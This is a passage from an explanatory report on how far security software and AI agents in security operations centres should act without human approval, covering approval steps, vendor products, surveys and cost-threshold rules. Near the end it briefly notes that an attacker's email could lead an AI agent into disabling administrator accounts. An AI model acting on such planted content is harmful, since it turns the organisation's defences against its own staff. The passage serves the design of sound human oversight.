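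Whether an action is reversible in practice also depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. If software locks the wrong account at 11:00, the user will complain almost immediately, but at 02:45 the lockout may go unnoticed for hours. This is a problem for letting software take reversible actions by itself at night, when they take longest to undo.

The case for human control doesn't justify requiring a person's approval for every automated response. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that people should be able to review, interrupt or redirect an automated response that could affect essential systems or disrupt users. He also accepts that some protective steps, such as preventing a user from opening more sessions, can begin before an investigation is finished. These steps may disrupt legitimate work, but Bugal thinks some organisations would rather take a reversible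 precaution than let a possible attack continue.

Waiting for a person to approve an automated response can also do permanent harm, because nobody can take back mail that an intruder has copied. Approval is worth the delay only if the reviewer is likely to catch the system's mistake, and if that mistake would do more damage than the attack would during the delay.

### Who answers for the decision

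TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, by a field chief technology officer at the security software company Splunk, makes the accountability argument from a manager's point of view. When an AI system acts independently, someone in the organisation, usually the chief information security officer, still has to explain to the board and regulators what happened. Petrillo adds that a serious incident requires someone to coordinate colleagues and produce reports that stand up to scrutiny.

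The obvious reply is that whoever sets the policy can take responsibility for it. Suppose the Rotterdam firm's security chief approves a playbook that locks accounts after a foreign login and a new forwarding rule. If the playbook locks out the clerk by mistake, the chief can tell the board what it does, why the firm adopted it and who tested it. This may be a better explanation than an analyst could give after approving forty requests that night.

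Organisations already give this kind of consent in advance. Sophos, which runs a SOC for hire, describes three arrangements in its *MDR threat response*, including "Authorize", under which the customer lets Sophos contain threats first and explain afterwards. People at Sophos may still make the decisions, but nobody at the customer approves each one. NIS2 likewise requires management to approve security measures, but not each use of them.

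The reply seems right for fixed playbooks, but it is less convincing if nobody really chose the policy. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, customers who hadn't sorted their devices into groups got a default that depended on when they set up Defender for Endpoint. Those who did so before 16 August 2020 had to approve every action on a file, while those who joined later got full automation. A manager who never opened the settings may therefore have either policy, depending on when the firm signed up, and would have trouble explaining it as a considered decision.

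AI agents also make it harder to take responsibility for actions in advance. The security chief can state exactly what a playbook will do, but can usually state only what an agent mustn't do. Those limits have little effect unless something enforces them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a later Strike48 survey of 534 security and IT leaders. In it, 46% required technical enforcement of an agent's limits before they would trust it to act alone, and 53% wanted a full record of each action and the data behind it. An organisation can answer for an action that nobody approved individually if it has enforced limits, a good record and a named owner. Otherwise, an approval step may be the only point at which anyone takes responsibility.

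### How operators hold back automatic responses

Operators can restrain automatic responses in several ways and often combine them. The differences between these methods matter most at night, when a request for a decision may go unanswered.

| Restraint | What the software does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Prepares a response and waits | The request expires, or the response goes ahead, depending on the settings |
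| Observe-only mode | Investigates or records what it would have done, but can't act | The attack continues until someone reads the findings |
| Never-isolate list | Acts on ordinary machines but leaves the listed ones connected | A listed machine stays connected even if an intruder is using it |
| Confidence threshold | Acts when it is sure enough and refers other cases to a person | The uncertain cases wait |
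| Limit on the number of actions | Acts until it reaches the limit | Everything beyond the limit waits |

An approval step requires someone to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint lets customers require approval for actions on all files, or only on those in certain places, such as operating system folders. If nobody answers a request within seven days, it expires and the software treats it as rejected. Under Sophos's "Collaborate" arrangement, Sophos staff need written permission before they act, but the customer can tick a box that lets them go ahead if they have phoned every contact and nobody has responded. If the clerk's firm hired Sophos on these terms, unanswered calls would lead to a lockout only if the firm had ticked the box.

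When a person must approve each fix, threats can also go untreated without anyone intending it. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) says that a firm still using the older default may have spent years detecting malware, proposing to remove it and letting the proposals expire. Everywan sells managed security, so it benefits from this worry, and it doesn't claim to have counted such firms. Microsoft recommends full automation and reports that customers who use it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower settings. But customers chose or inherited their settings, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and the figure doesn't show how many harmless files the software removed.

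Observe-only mode is the most cautious way to use an agent. In ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents for SOCs, says its agents collect evidence but have no privileges to change anything. AgentSOC, a research design, starts its responses in a dry-run mode that produces a log for audit. Before letting the system act, a team could compare these logs with what its analysts did. Sophos offers a "Notify Only" arrangement but advises against using it for long because its staff can't contain threats in that mode. Microsoft's "no automated response" setting goes further than observation. According to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*, no automated investigation runs under this setting, so analysts get no verdict to check.

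A never-isolate list protects the machines whose loss would hurt the organisation most, such as the server that handles every employee's login. Those machines are also valuable to attackers, so somebody needs to be available to respond when one of them triggers an alert. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, because software will treat a critical server installed last month like any other machine until it is added. Sophos provides a related but narrower list, which keeps its staff from remotely accessing sensitive devices.

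Marie Curie, a UK charity, combines a confidence threshold with staff approval. Under the procedure in its *Email Pending Investigations*, Microsoft's software automatically deletes an email only if it classifies the email as certain to be phishing. Staff review the uncertain cases at least once a week. But pending actions in Microsoft's email tool expire after a week, so some may lapse if staff are a day or two late. Even when staff are on time, a phishing email could stay in someone's inbox for several days.

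Limits on the number of actions guard against one wrong verdict spreading across the organisation. According to Everywan's reading of the documentation on 31 August 2026, a Microsoft investigation needs approval to expand to ten or more devices that share a suspicious file or other item. Microsoft was due to stop letting analysts start these investigations by hand the next day, though its notice didn't mention removing pending actions. The limit makes sense if the software has mistaken a common, harmless program for malware. But a real attack that spreads quickly will also reach ten devices, and the software will then wait for approval when delay does the most harm.

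### What practitioners say about trust

Most security workers in the available studies want help from AI but don't want it to have the final say. Of the 58 professionals whom Boughton and Reid surveyed, 19% highly trusted AI recommendations and 34% partially trusted them. About 29% said their organisation let AI act by itself only in low-impact situations. But 84% said AI had succeeded in filtering or reducing irrelevant alerts. The researchers recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn and didn't define AI for them, so the respondents may not represent SOC analysts generally and may have had different kinds of software in mind.

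*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) summarises two studies of analysts using language models that both support keeping decisions with people. In the first, 45 analysts used GPT-4 over ten months, mainly to understand commands, scripts and system data, not to make decisions for them. In the second, which involved experiments with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while analysts who worked with the model could produce more readable and consistent ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the first study may show more about how analysts treated an early model than about what they would delegate now.

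Trust may also grow as analysts gain some control over the tool. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers spent more than a year building in one SOC, where analysts could use it for the last four months. The analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and became more comfortable trusting it as they shaped its behaviour to suit their work. These results come from a single SOC and a tool the researchers built themselves, and the reuse rate doesn't prove that the output was correct.

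Analysts don't always perform best with the tools they prefer. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, 2022), 24 participants tried six commercial SOAR tools. Senior participants preferred a balance between automation and help with their own decisions, which fits the case for keeping people involved. But participants tended to do slightly worse with the tools they liked better. Surveys of trust therefore explain why operators keep approval steps, but are weak evidence that the steps work.

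The vendor surveys find less agreement about approval. According to ITPro's November 2026 report on the Dropzone AI survey, 39% of respondents used AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and the same share used it for autonomous investigations. A quarter worried that incorrect AI investigations or actions would affect security. When asked what they wanted, 23% chose AI that investigates from end to end by itself, and 22% chose the same with human approval. More than half of alerts went uninvestigated, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigated every one, which helps explain why teams adopt tools they don't entirely trust. Dropzone AI sells software to address this problem, and ITPro doesn't give the sample size.

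Two Strike48 surveys suggest that security teams are deploying AI agents faster than they are coming to trust them. In May 2026, 84% of 100 leaders thought agents should do first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to fully automate even its most basic tasks. By November, 74% of 534 leaders surveyed had deployed agents, Infosecurity Magazine reported. People carried out or approved every action in 47% of teams, while 23% let agents act within set boundaries and 30% gave them high or full autonomy. Strike48 compares the 74% with 36% in May, but the earlier figure came from a much smaller sample and counted agents in production for a single use, so the real growth may be smaller.

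Many of these operators want approval only until the AI has proved itself. In the November survey, the most common condition for trusting agents to act alone was proven accuracy in the leaders' own environment over time, named by 57%. Help Net Security's contributor describes teams that begin by approving every recommendation and then let the AI act within limits on types of alert it has handled well. A long enough record of correct verdicts could persuade these operators to drop approval for the clerk's lockout. It wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a person must answer for each decision, or who is considering an action so damaging that even one mistake would be unacceptable.

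## The case for automatic decisions under human supervision

Many operators want to approve each action only until they trust the software. Another group, largely companies that sell security software, thinks teams should already let it act before a person reviews the action when its confidence in an attack is high. This puts people on the loop, roughly at Level 3 on the scale from Mohsin and colleagues. In the Rotterdam case, the software would lock the clerk's account at 02:44 and an analyst would review the lockout afterwards. Hardly anyone in this group wants to do without people, but they think approving actions one at a time is a poor use of people's time.

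### Containing first to buy time

An approval step requires someone to notice the request, read the evidence and decide. At night, it can take hours for anyone to notice. Microsoft's April 2026 blog post *The agentic SOC* argues that defenders will stay at a disadvantage as long as a person has to start their defence. The usual example is ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment. According to Microsoft, it can encrypt everything in under an hour.

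Under the proposed remedy, which is fairly narrow, software contains the attack and people make the later decisions, such as how to repair the damage and when to bring machines back online. After the software has shut out the suspected intruder, an analyst still judges the case and restores access if the software was wrong.

The strength of this argument depends on the attack. Ransomware does more damage with every minute it spreads. The intruder in the clerk's mailbox may need days to turn a stolen invoice into a payment, although any mail copied in the meantime cannot be taken back. The argument is also weaker for a SOC whose night analyst reliably answers within two minutes than for a firm with nobody awake at night.

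### Alerts that would otherwise go unread

For many alerts, the alternative to an automatic decision is that nobody looks, though critics tend to compare the software with a careful analyst. Microsoft's white paper *The Agentic SOC* reports that teams leave 42% of alerts uninvestigated, and Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a survey that found nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations.

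Prophet Security, which sells AI agents for SOCs, writes in an article for The Hacker News that analysts glance at basic data to decide which alerts deserve a full investigation, and skip low-severity ones to save time. A real attack with a low rating therefore stays at the bottom of the queue. Prophet's agent investigates every alert before an analyst sees it and changes the rating if the evidence warrants. It also tracks which detection rules produce the most false positives, so that engineers can fix those rules.

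Suppose a SOC gets 1,000 alerts a day and its analysts have time for 580. Of the other 420, four are real attacks. An agent that recognised only half of those would still catch two attacks that the analysts would have missed. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the 416 harmless alerts, the analysts would have about 21 extra cases to check. Most SOCs would probably accept that.

For the 580 alerts that analysts do read, the agent replaces a person, so it has to be about as good as one. The coverage argument also supports automatic investigation much better than automatic response, because a SOC could have software investigate all 1,000 alerts and still have it ask someone before locking an account.

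A related argument is that software can run the same checks every time. The interns Kersten and colleagues observed often skipped some kinds of evidence. In *Humans, agentic AI and the SOC*, Leehealey, an executive at Strike48, argues that agents can guarantee a minimum standard for every alert, so the outcome depends less on which analyst is on duty. However, he is arguing for better-prepared analysts, who would still make the decision.

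Consistency can also make mistakes easier to exploit. If an agent always treats forwarding to an accountancy firm as harmless, a thief who discovers this can use it against every organisation that runs the agent, whereas different analysts would miss different things. An agent that chooses its own steps may also be less consistent than a fixed playbook.

### Two hundred approvals in one shift

Supporters of automatic action also doubt that approval gives people much control. An analyst who had to approve 200 lockouts in an eight-hour shift, and did nothing else, would have 2 minutes 24 seconds for each. That is barely enough time to read the logs, and too little to phone anyone. If the software is nearly always right, an analyst who clicks "approve" without looking will nearly always be right too. The approval step then delays the response but adds little checking. The Australian Cyber Security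 Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published in May 2026, lists both "oversight fatigue" and overreliance on AI among the risks.

Under the alternative, the software would act on all 200 cases and the analyst would audit a random 20 of them, spending 24 minutes on each. If two of the 200 lockouts were wrong, the sample would have a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Over ten such shifts, the chance would rise to 88%. The audit would probably expose a recurring fault within a couple of weeks, but it would miss most individual mistakes and come too late to help a clerk who couldn't log in that morning.

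An audit that covers only the software's actions, such as locking accounts, would miss its most dangerous errors, which occur when it closes alerts about real attacks. Unlike wrongful lockouts, these errors prompt no complaints. Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that teams should review completed investigations to check whether the system classified alerts correctly, especially in the first 90 to 180 days.

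Human approval works much better when requests are rare, because an analyst who gets three in a shift can investigate each one properly. The argument is against a policy that sends everything to a person.

### What supporters leave to people

Most of the arguments for automatic decisions under human supervision come from companies that profit if customers accept them, yet all of these companies keep some role for people. CrowdStrike sells Charlotte AI, an assistant that triages alerts and takes action with what the company calls bounded autonomy (CrowdStrike, 2025). Customers define what data the model can use, how it behaves and when it acts. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a workflow uses the triage result and company policy to determine whether to contain a device.

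CrowdStrike also says that AI agents alone aren't enough and that analysts keep control over final decisions. That fits the example only if setting the policy counts as making the decision. CrowdStrike's advertised accuracy rating measures how often the AI's triage matches the decisions of the company's own analysts, so a mistake that both make counts as a success.

Prophet Security admits that the fully autonomous SOC hasn't arrived, and it wants analysts to review verdicts and tell the agent about the organisation. Elastic Security Labs' *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* promotes software that contains threats and gives evidence for each action so that analysts can check and override it. Blackpoint Cyber released an agent in July 2026 that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself, but only when it identifies them with high confidence, according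 to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

Microsoft's white paper sorts agents' actions into three tiers. An agent may add background information to an alert by itself but needs a person's approval to isolate an account, and only a person may declare a breach. This is stricter than one might expect, because Microsoft's Defender software already disables accounts without approval. The April blog post explains the difference by describing two layers. Built-in defences act automatically on high-confidence threats under fixed policies, while agents do the more open-ended analysis. But both documents also describe a later stage in which agents isolate devices by themselves, so Microsoft seems to regard some of these approvals as temporary.

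ITBusinessNet's *Why “Agentic AI” in the SOC Still Needs Human Oversight* (2026) argues against full autonomy, but it too accepts that analysts needn't approve each step of an investigation. It calls for their approval before software suspends accounts or isolates computers. The two sides therefore mostly agree that software may investigate alone, and their main dispute is about containment.

In a May 2026 document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre officially backs part of the vendors' case. It expects AI to help defenders set priorities, detect threats and respond faster, with less repetitive work. In its scenario for a SOC, a platform links data from accounts, computers, networks and cloud services, and gives analysts a ranked list of incidents. The organisation gradually comes to trust the platform to suppress false positives, and analysts reach the worst threats sooner. When several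 incidents happen at once, AI could also triage alerts and run many playbooks in parallel "at machine speed", while people oversee high-impact decisions.

The scenario is invented, and the document has no measurements of these benefits. It advises buyers to test tools in their own environment with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, rather than rely only on vendors' claims and demonstrations.

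The Australian Cyber Security Centre's limits on automatic action are also hard to apply to the clerk's case. It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and says that any autonomous actions should be narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Locking an account changes its state, so the first rule seems to require approval at 02:44. The second would let the software lock the account immediately if the firm had approved such lockouts beforehand. A firm could reconcile the two by counting its advance approval as the human approval, but a stricter reader could object that nobody would then be approving the individual lockout.

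### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft added automatic attack disruption to Defender in 2023. According to Microsoft, it works in three stages. The software first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. It then identifies the accounts and devices the attacker controls, and finally contains them.

The software doesn't act on one odd login alone. In the clerk's case, the forwarding rule would be an important second signal, and Microsoft requires customers to log changes to inbox rules for the feature to work properly. But Microsoft builds the detectors and trains the models behind them partly on past incidents, so the Rotterdam firm couldn't work out in advance, as it could with its own playbook, exactly which combination of events would lock an account.

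The main actions differ in how much they block:

| Action | What it blocks | How staff reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Communication between the device and others that run Defender | Release it from containment |
| Isolate device (in preview) | Most of the device's network traffic, except to security services | Release it, or wait for the time limit |
| Contain user | Use of the account on protected devices | Undo the containment |
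| Disable user | The account itself | Enable the account again |

"Contain device" works even on a device without Microsoft's software. According to a Microsoft employee quoted in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, Microsoft sets all its protected devices to block communication with the suspect one. For the clerk, only "disable user" would clearly help, because the intruder is reading cloud email from a computer the firm doesn't control.

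Customers can exempt accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses, but Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it because exemptions weaken the protection. To opt out entirely, a customer has to open a support case and explain why. Alerts then continue, but the automatic actions stop. The version for small businesses has the feature built in, so customers don't have to switch it on.

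Microsoft notes that attack disruption in Defender can contain devices without approval, even where the settings require approval for fixes. A cautious manager who chose "require approval for all folders" might reasonably but wrongly believe that a person would approve every action.

A tag and a yellow banner on the incident show staff what the software did. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how they can release a device or enable an account with a few clicks. In the small-business version, only someone with the Security Administrator role can do this. If the only person with that role at the clerk's firm is on a flight, the lockout lasts until they land. Some organisations also run scripts that keep every current employee's account enabled, and such a script could undo a correct lockout and let the intruder back in.

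Microsoft says it tests new detectors in audit mode, releases them gradually and keeps confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data. The April blog post gives 99.99%. If both figures mean precision, up to 100 of every 10,000 containments could be mistakes at 99%, compared with one at 99.99%. That difference matters to a customer deciding whether to exempt the payroll office. Neither figure covers attacks that the software missed.

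### Firewalls and spam filters as precedents

Organisations have let security software act without approval for decades. Firewalls drop connections, spam filters divert email, and intrusion prevention systems block traffic that matches known attacks. An administrator sets the rules and adjusts them when users complain. Supporters of automatic containment can fairly say that it extends this practice, and that anyone who objects to it in principle should explain why firewalls are acceptable.

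The usual answer is that mistakes by these older tools do less damage. A firewall that wrongly drops a connection stops one program from reaching one address, and the administrator can find the rule responsible and change it. An email wrongly marked as spam is normally still in the junk folder. Disabling an account, however, can cut someone off from every system they use, and isolating a server affects everyone who depends on it. Reversing either action later doesn't undo the disruption it has already caused.

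Microsoft distinguishes attack disruption from older methods that block on "a single indicator of compromise". The software combines many signals to infer that an attacker controls an account. This should make it more accurate than a rule based on one address, but also makes a wrong decision harder for the customer to explain or fix.

A closer precedent is the automatic lockout after failed logins, which NIST's controls provide for. It can inconvenience the clerk as much as a lockout by Defender, but a simple count triggers it, and many of these locks expire after a few minutes. This precedent shows that organisations will tolerate automatic lockouts when anyone can check the rule.

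Vendors can make the firewall precedent fit better by limiting what each automated action does. "Contain user" restricts an account on protected devices without disabling it everywhere. For critical machines, Microsoft says it blocks specific mechanisms that attackers use to spread, and Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that even compromised critical systems can stay in operation. Blocking one kind of traffic from an infected server is not very different from what a firewall does. But the long history of automatic firewalls is little reason to let software shut down the server that handles every employee's login on its own, because that is a very different kind of action.

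## The case for setting approval by the cost of a mistake

A third group thinks software should act alone only when a wrong action would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and should otherwise wait for a person's approval. The Rotterdam firm could, for example, let software take the clerk's laptop off the network at 02:45 but require approval to shut down the server that handles every employee's login. The security agencies' advice on high-impact actions fits this view, though it leaves each organisation to decide which actions need approval.

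### How supporters sort actions

Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, told IT-Online that the consequences of an action should determine how far it is automated. Software can gather evidence or isolate one computer with little or no approval. It should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the organisation or change who has access to what, and some actions should be off limits entirely. He wants leaders to decide which processes can tolerate immediate action, accepting that staff may have to reverse some actions by hand, perhaps 1% or 2% of them, which is an illustrative figure and not a measured one.

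*The Line in the Sand*, a blog post by D3 Security, which sells AI for SOCs, uses four criteria to decide what should stay with people: how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo, whether the decision has legal consequences, how ambiguous the case is, and how easily an attacker could manipulate the decision. Under the second, people decide whether to notify a regulator, even if the software is good at analysing the evidence. On the third, D3 Security argues that a model's confidence means less when an attack is unlike anything the model has seen before.

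The idea predates AI agents. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) sorts responses by benefit (whether they address a confirmed threat) and regret (whether they could disrupt the organisation). It recommends adding automation first where the threat is unconfirmed but the action is harmless, such as blocking a suspicious address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted. It recommends more investigation where the threat is unconfirmed and the action could be disruptive. It also points out that many organisations insist on approving their own automated responses but let antivirus software take the same actions without knowing how it decides.

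*Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) turned this into a procedure for handling lists of addresses, websites and files linked to attacks. Software first discards the false positives and anything the organisation already blocks. If an item is on a list of resources the organisation relies on, the software sends it to an analyst. It then checks whether anyone there has ever used the remaining items, and blocks those that nobody has. In pilot work, up to 99% of the items that weren't false positives passed this last test. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran a pilot of this kind with state and local governments.

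The 99% is an upper figure from the laboratory that developed the method, and it measures how many items were eligible for blocking, not how many blocks were harmless. CISA has since archived the paper as possibly out of date. But the method has the advantage that nobody needs to know whether a threat is genuine if blocking it would do almost no harm.

### The threshold for acting alone

For actions that cause some loss, the choice depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the alert is about a real attack, the loss *C* from acting on harmless activity, and the extra loss *D* if a real attack continues while the software waits for a person. Assume for now that the person is always right and that review is free.

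If the software acts at once, it loses *C* whenever the activity was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it waits, it loses *D* whenever the attack was real, so the expected cost is *pD*. The cost of containing a real attack is the same either way and cancels out. Acting at once is therefore better when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pD*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Two invented cases show how far the threshold can move.

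| | Isolating a laptop | Shutting down a plant controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting wrongly (*C*) | €200 | €2,000,000 |
| Extra loss from waiting (*D*) | €20,000 | €500,000 |
| Threshold | About 1% | 80% |
| Expected cost of acting if *p* is 50% | €100 | €1,000,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting if *p* is 50% | €10,000 | €250,000 |

An alert with a 50% chance of being real easily justifies isolating the laptop but not stopping the plant. Isolating the laptop is still justified at the 1% threshold, even though 99 of every 100 isolations would be mistakes. Those 99 mistakes would cost €19,800 in total, slightly less than the €20,000 lost by waiting on the one real attack.

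*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived the general form of this rule for a program that offered to add meetings to people's calendars, and noted that the threshold changes with circumstances. If wrongly locking the clerk's account costs €400 on an ordinary night, and waiting costs €10,000 if the login is hostile, the threshold is about 4%. If the clerk has to release the payroll at 03:00 and a wrong lockout would cost €50,000, the threshold rises to 83%. A fixed list that treats "lock an account" as a low-impact action would not account for this change.

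The rule also treats the decision as a single choice, although a SOC usually receives more evidence as an attack develops. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models a defender who keeps updating the estimate of whether an intruder is present and chooses when to respond. The paper proves that a threshold rule is still among the best strategies for defending one server, but the proof doesn't extend to networks with many servers, which most SOCs defend.

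### Relaxing the assumptions

Reviewers make mistakes, which makes asking them less valuable and so lowers the threshold. Suppose the person reviewing the plant shutdown wrongly approves it for 20% of harmless alerts and wrongly rejects it for 10% of real attacks, and that a rejected real attack costs €5 million. Review then prevents 80% of wrong shutdowns, so it saves €1.6 million per harmless alert instead of €2 million. For a real attack, the expected loss from asking rises from €500,000 to €950,000. The threshold falls from 80% to about 63%.

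Reviewers' time also costs money. If each review costs *k*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *D*). For the laptop, a €50 review lowers it from 0.99% to 0.74%. If review cost €200 or more, asking would never be the cheapest choice.

Once review has a cost, ignoring some alerts also makes sense. Horvitz shows that adding the option of asking a person produces two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. Suppose an unreviewed attack on the laptop costs €120,000. A €50 review is then worthwhile if *p* is above 0.05%, so the software should close alerts below that level, refer those between 0.05% and 0.74% to a person, and isolate the laptop above 0.74%. For the plant controller, where an unreviewed attack costs €5 million, the software should ask a person when *p* is between about 0.001% and 80%. Under this rule, people therefore make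 very few of the laptop decisions and almost all of the plant decisions.

A third problem is that *p* may be wrong. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the alerts that score 90% turn out to be real. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, cites Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for the theory that costs alone can determine the threshold, but only if the model is calibrated and the data is representative and plentiful. These conditions are hard to meet when attackers change their methods to avoid detection.

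If the software is poorly calibrated, the organisation should require a higher score when it is overconfident and a lower one when it is underconfident. The probability at which action is worthwhile stays the same. Suppose the software reports 90% for the plant controller when the true figure is 70%. It shuts the plant down at an expected cost of €600,000, compared with €350,000 for waiting. The same error wouldn't matter for the laptop, because both figures are far above the 1% threshold.

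Wrong actions don't always happen one at a time. If a faulty rule isolates 500 laptops in a morning, the cost is probably much more than 500 times €200, because the help desk can't cope and whole departments stop work. If the total is €3 million, each wrong isolation costs €6,000 and the threshold rises to 23%. A limit on the number of actions may be a better remedy than a higher threshold, because it still lets the software handle one-off cases. But someone must be able to lift the limit quickly when a real attack spreads.

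### Smaller steps

When an action has a high cost, a system can choose a different action or wait instead of asking a person. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) models a defender who can reset the system, defend it in some other way, or wait during an attack. When intrusion attempts cost nothing until one succeeds, the best policy is to reset if resetting has a low cost, defend if only defending does, and wait if both have a high cost.

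At the plant, software might block remote connections to the controller but leave it running. If a mistaken block cost €20,000 and a correct one prevented the whole €500,000 loss, the threshold would be about 4%. If a correct block prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be about 7%. The software could block the connections immediately, and a person could then decide about the shutdown. This only helps if someone has designed a smaller action that obstructs the attacker and has checked that the plant runs safely without the connections.

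### Five common actions

The table sorts five actions by the harm a mistake would typically do. The last column is a starting point, since that harm varies between organisations.

| Action | If it is a mistake | How the mistake comes to light | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Wastes computing time, may expose private data | Through access logs, if someone checks them | Software |
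| Closing an alert | A real attack continues | Often only when the damage appears | Software for well-tested types, with audits |
| Isolating a laptop | One person can't work | The user complains | Software |
| Disabling an administrator | Staff may be unable to fix other problems, including the attack | Quickly, if the administrator is at work | Usually a person |
| Stopping a production server | Customers or whole departments lose a service | Almost immediately | A person |

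Closing an alert is riskier than it looks. It changes nothing on any computer and an analyst can reopen the alert later, but wrong closures prompt no complaints, so nobody has a reason to reopen it. The loss from a wrong closure is also larger than *D*, because *D* covers only the delay before a person responds, and after a wrong closure there may be no response at all.

In the laptop example, closing an alert without review was worthwhile only if the chance of a real attack was below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If 99% of an agent's closures were correct and the other 1% were real attacks, the missed attacks would cost an average of €1,000 per closed alert, while skipping each review would save €50. D3 Security accepts automatic closing of low-severity alerts if the organisation understands its false-negative rate well, which is hard to do unless people check a sample of closed alerts. The calculation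 changes for alerts that the SOC has no time to read, because closing one is little worse than leaving it in the queue.

Disabling an administrator's account is the hardest of the five to place. In the framework from Mohsin and colleagues, software at Level 2 waits for confirmation before it isolates critical servers or privileged accounts. But an intruder with an administrator's powers can create new accounts and turn off logging, so waiting is expensive too. If a wrong lockout costs €10,000 and the delay costs €200,000, the threshold is about 5%. A firm with several administrators on call might reasonably let software disable the account without confirmation, but a firm with only one probably should not.

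The same difficulty applies to any rule based on how important a system is. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, by Lee, Fan and colleagues, presents an early cost model that gives firewalls and routers five points for importance and a Windows workstation one. The model multiplies both the damage from an attack and the cost of responding by these points, so importance doesn't affect which is larger. Importance also doesn't change *C* / (*C* + *D*) if it raises both costs in proportion. It is a reason to require approval only if it raises the cost of a mistaken response proportionally more than the cost of a delayed one, as at the plant.

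### Putting the limits into software

Several designs turn these criteria into levels of autonomy. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), which covers AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, scores each action as a weighted sum of five factors, including how many systems the action affects and how uncertain the evidence is. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgements. In the paper's worked example, a change to firewall rules scores 8.5 and needs sign-off from several people, while a rollback with moderate reach normally does not.

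In a weighted sum, a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another, so an irreversible action that affects only one system might get a moderate total. The design's policy and legal constraints could catch such a case. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) addresses the problem more directly, though for banks rather than SOCs. It rates agents by the number of steps they take between human checks, how reversible their actions are and how far a failure could reach. But it holds that detecting or reversing mistakes can't be enough if a harm is irreversible and larger than the organisation is willing to accept. In that case, the organisation has to deny the agent permission or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation.

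*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a research design for SOCs, lets its agent take only reversible actions by itself, such as ending a session. Permanent changes, such as wiping data, need a person. Before any containment action, the system tests it on a simulated copy of the network to check for problems such as cutting off the only working DNS server. The copy mirrors the network's layout, so it could predict that kind of failure, but it probably couldn't predict that the clerk has a payroll to release at 03:00.

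Slankamenac argues that the limits belong in the agent's permissions and not just in its instructions. An agent told not to disable administrator accounts will probably comply, but if it lacks permission to disable them, it can't do so even if an attacker's email causes it to try. D3 Security similarly proposes a catalogue of actions with a risk level for each. When the agent requests an action, separate software with fixed rules carries it out, sends it for approval or refuses it.

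In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues sort SOC work differently, by how much thought, attention and coordination it requires. They consider carrying out a technical response one of the easiest tasks to automate, but say that choosing the response needs careful thought by a team. They define four roles for agents, from assistants that never act alone to "operators" that can contain attacks under limited delegation. They haven't tested the framework in a working SOC. Mental effort is also a poor guide to consequences, because once someone has made the decision, stopping a production server takes no more thought than isolating a laptop, even though it can do more damage.

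### Missing numbers

Critics from both sides can object that few organisations know *C* or *D*. Lee and colleagues warned that trying to quantify every factor is usually misleading, and recommended comparing relative costs. *Survivor* (2019), a system that selects responses to intrusions, uses labels such as "low" and "high" because its designers assumed that organisations lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions.

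Rough numbers are enough for some decisions. If waiting on the laptop cost only €2,000, a tenth of the original estimate, the threshold would rise to 9%, and software that was 60% sure should still act. But if waiting at the plant cost €5 million, ten times the estimate, the threshold would fall from 80% to 29%, and the right response at 60% confidence would change from waiting to acting. The rule is least reliable for the decisions people argue about most, where both costs are large.

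Organisations can also set a threshold without estimating costs, though Horvitz notes that any threshold implies a view about them. A firm that won't isolate a laptop unless the software is 99% sure is acting as if a wrong isolation cost 99 times as much as the delay. If a wrong isolation costs €200, the implied cost of the delay is about €2. The firm probably doesn't believe the delay costs so little, but it may have good reasons for caution, such as fear of a faulty rule.

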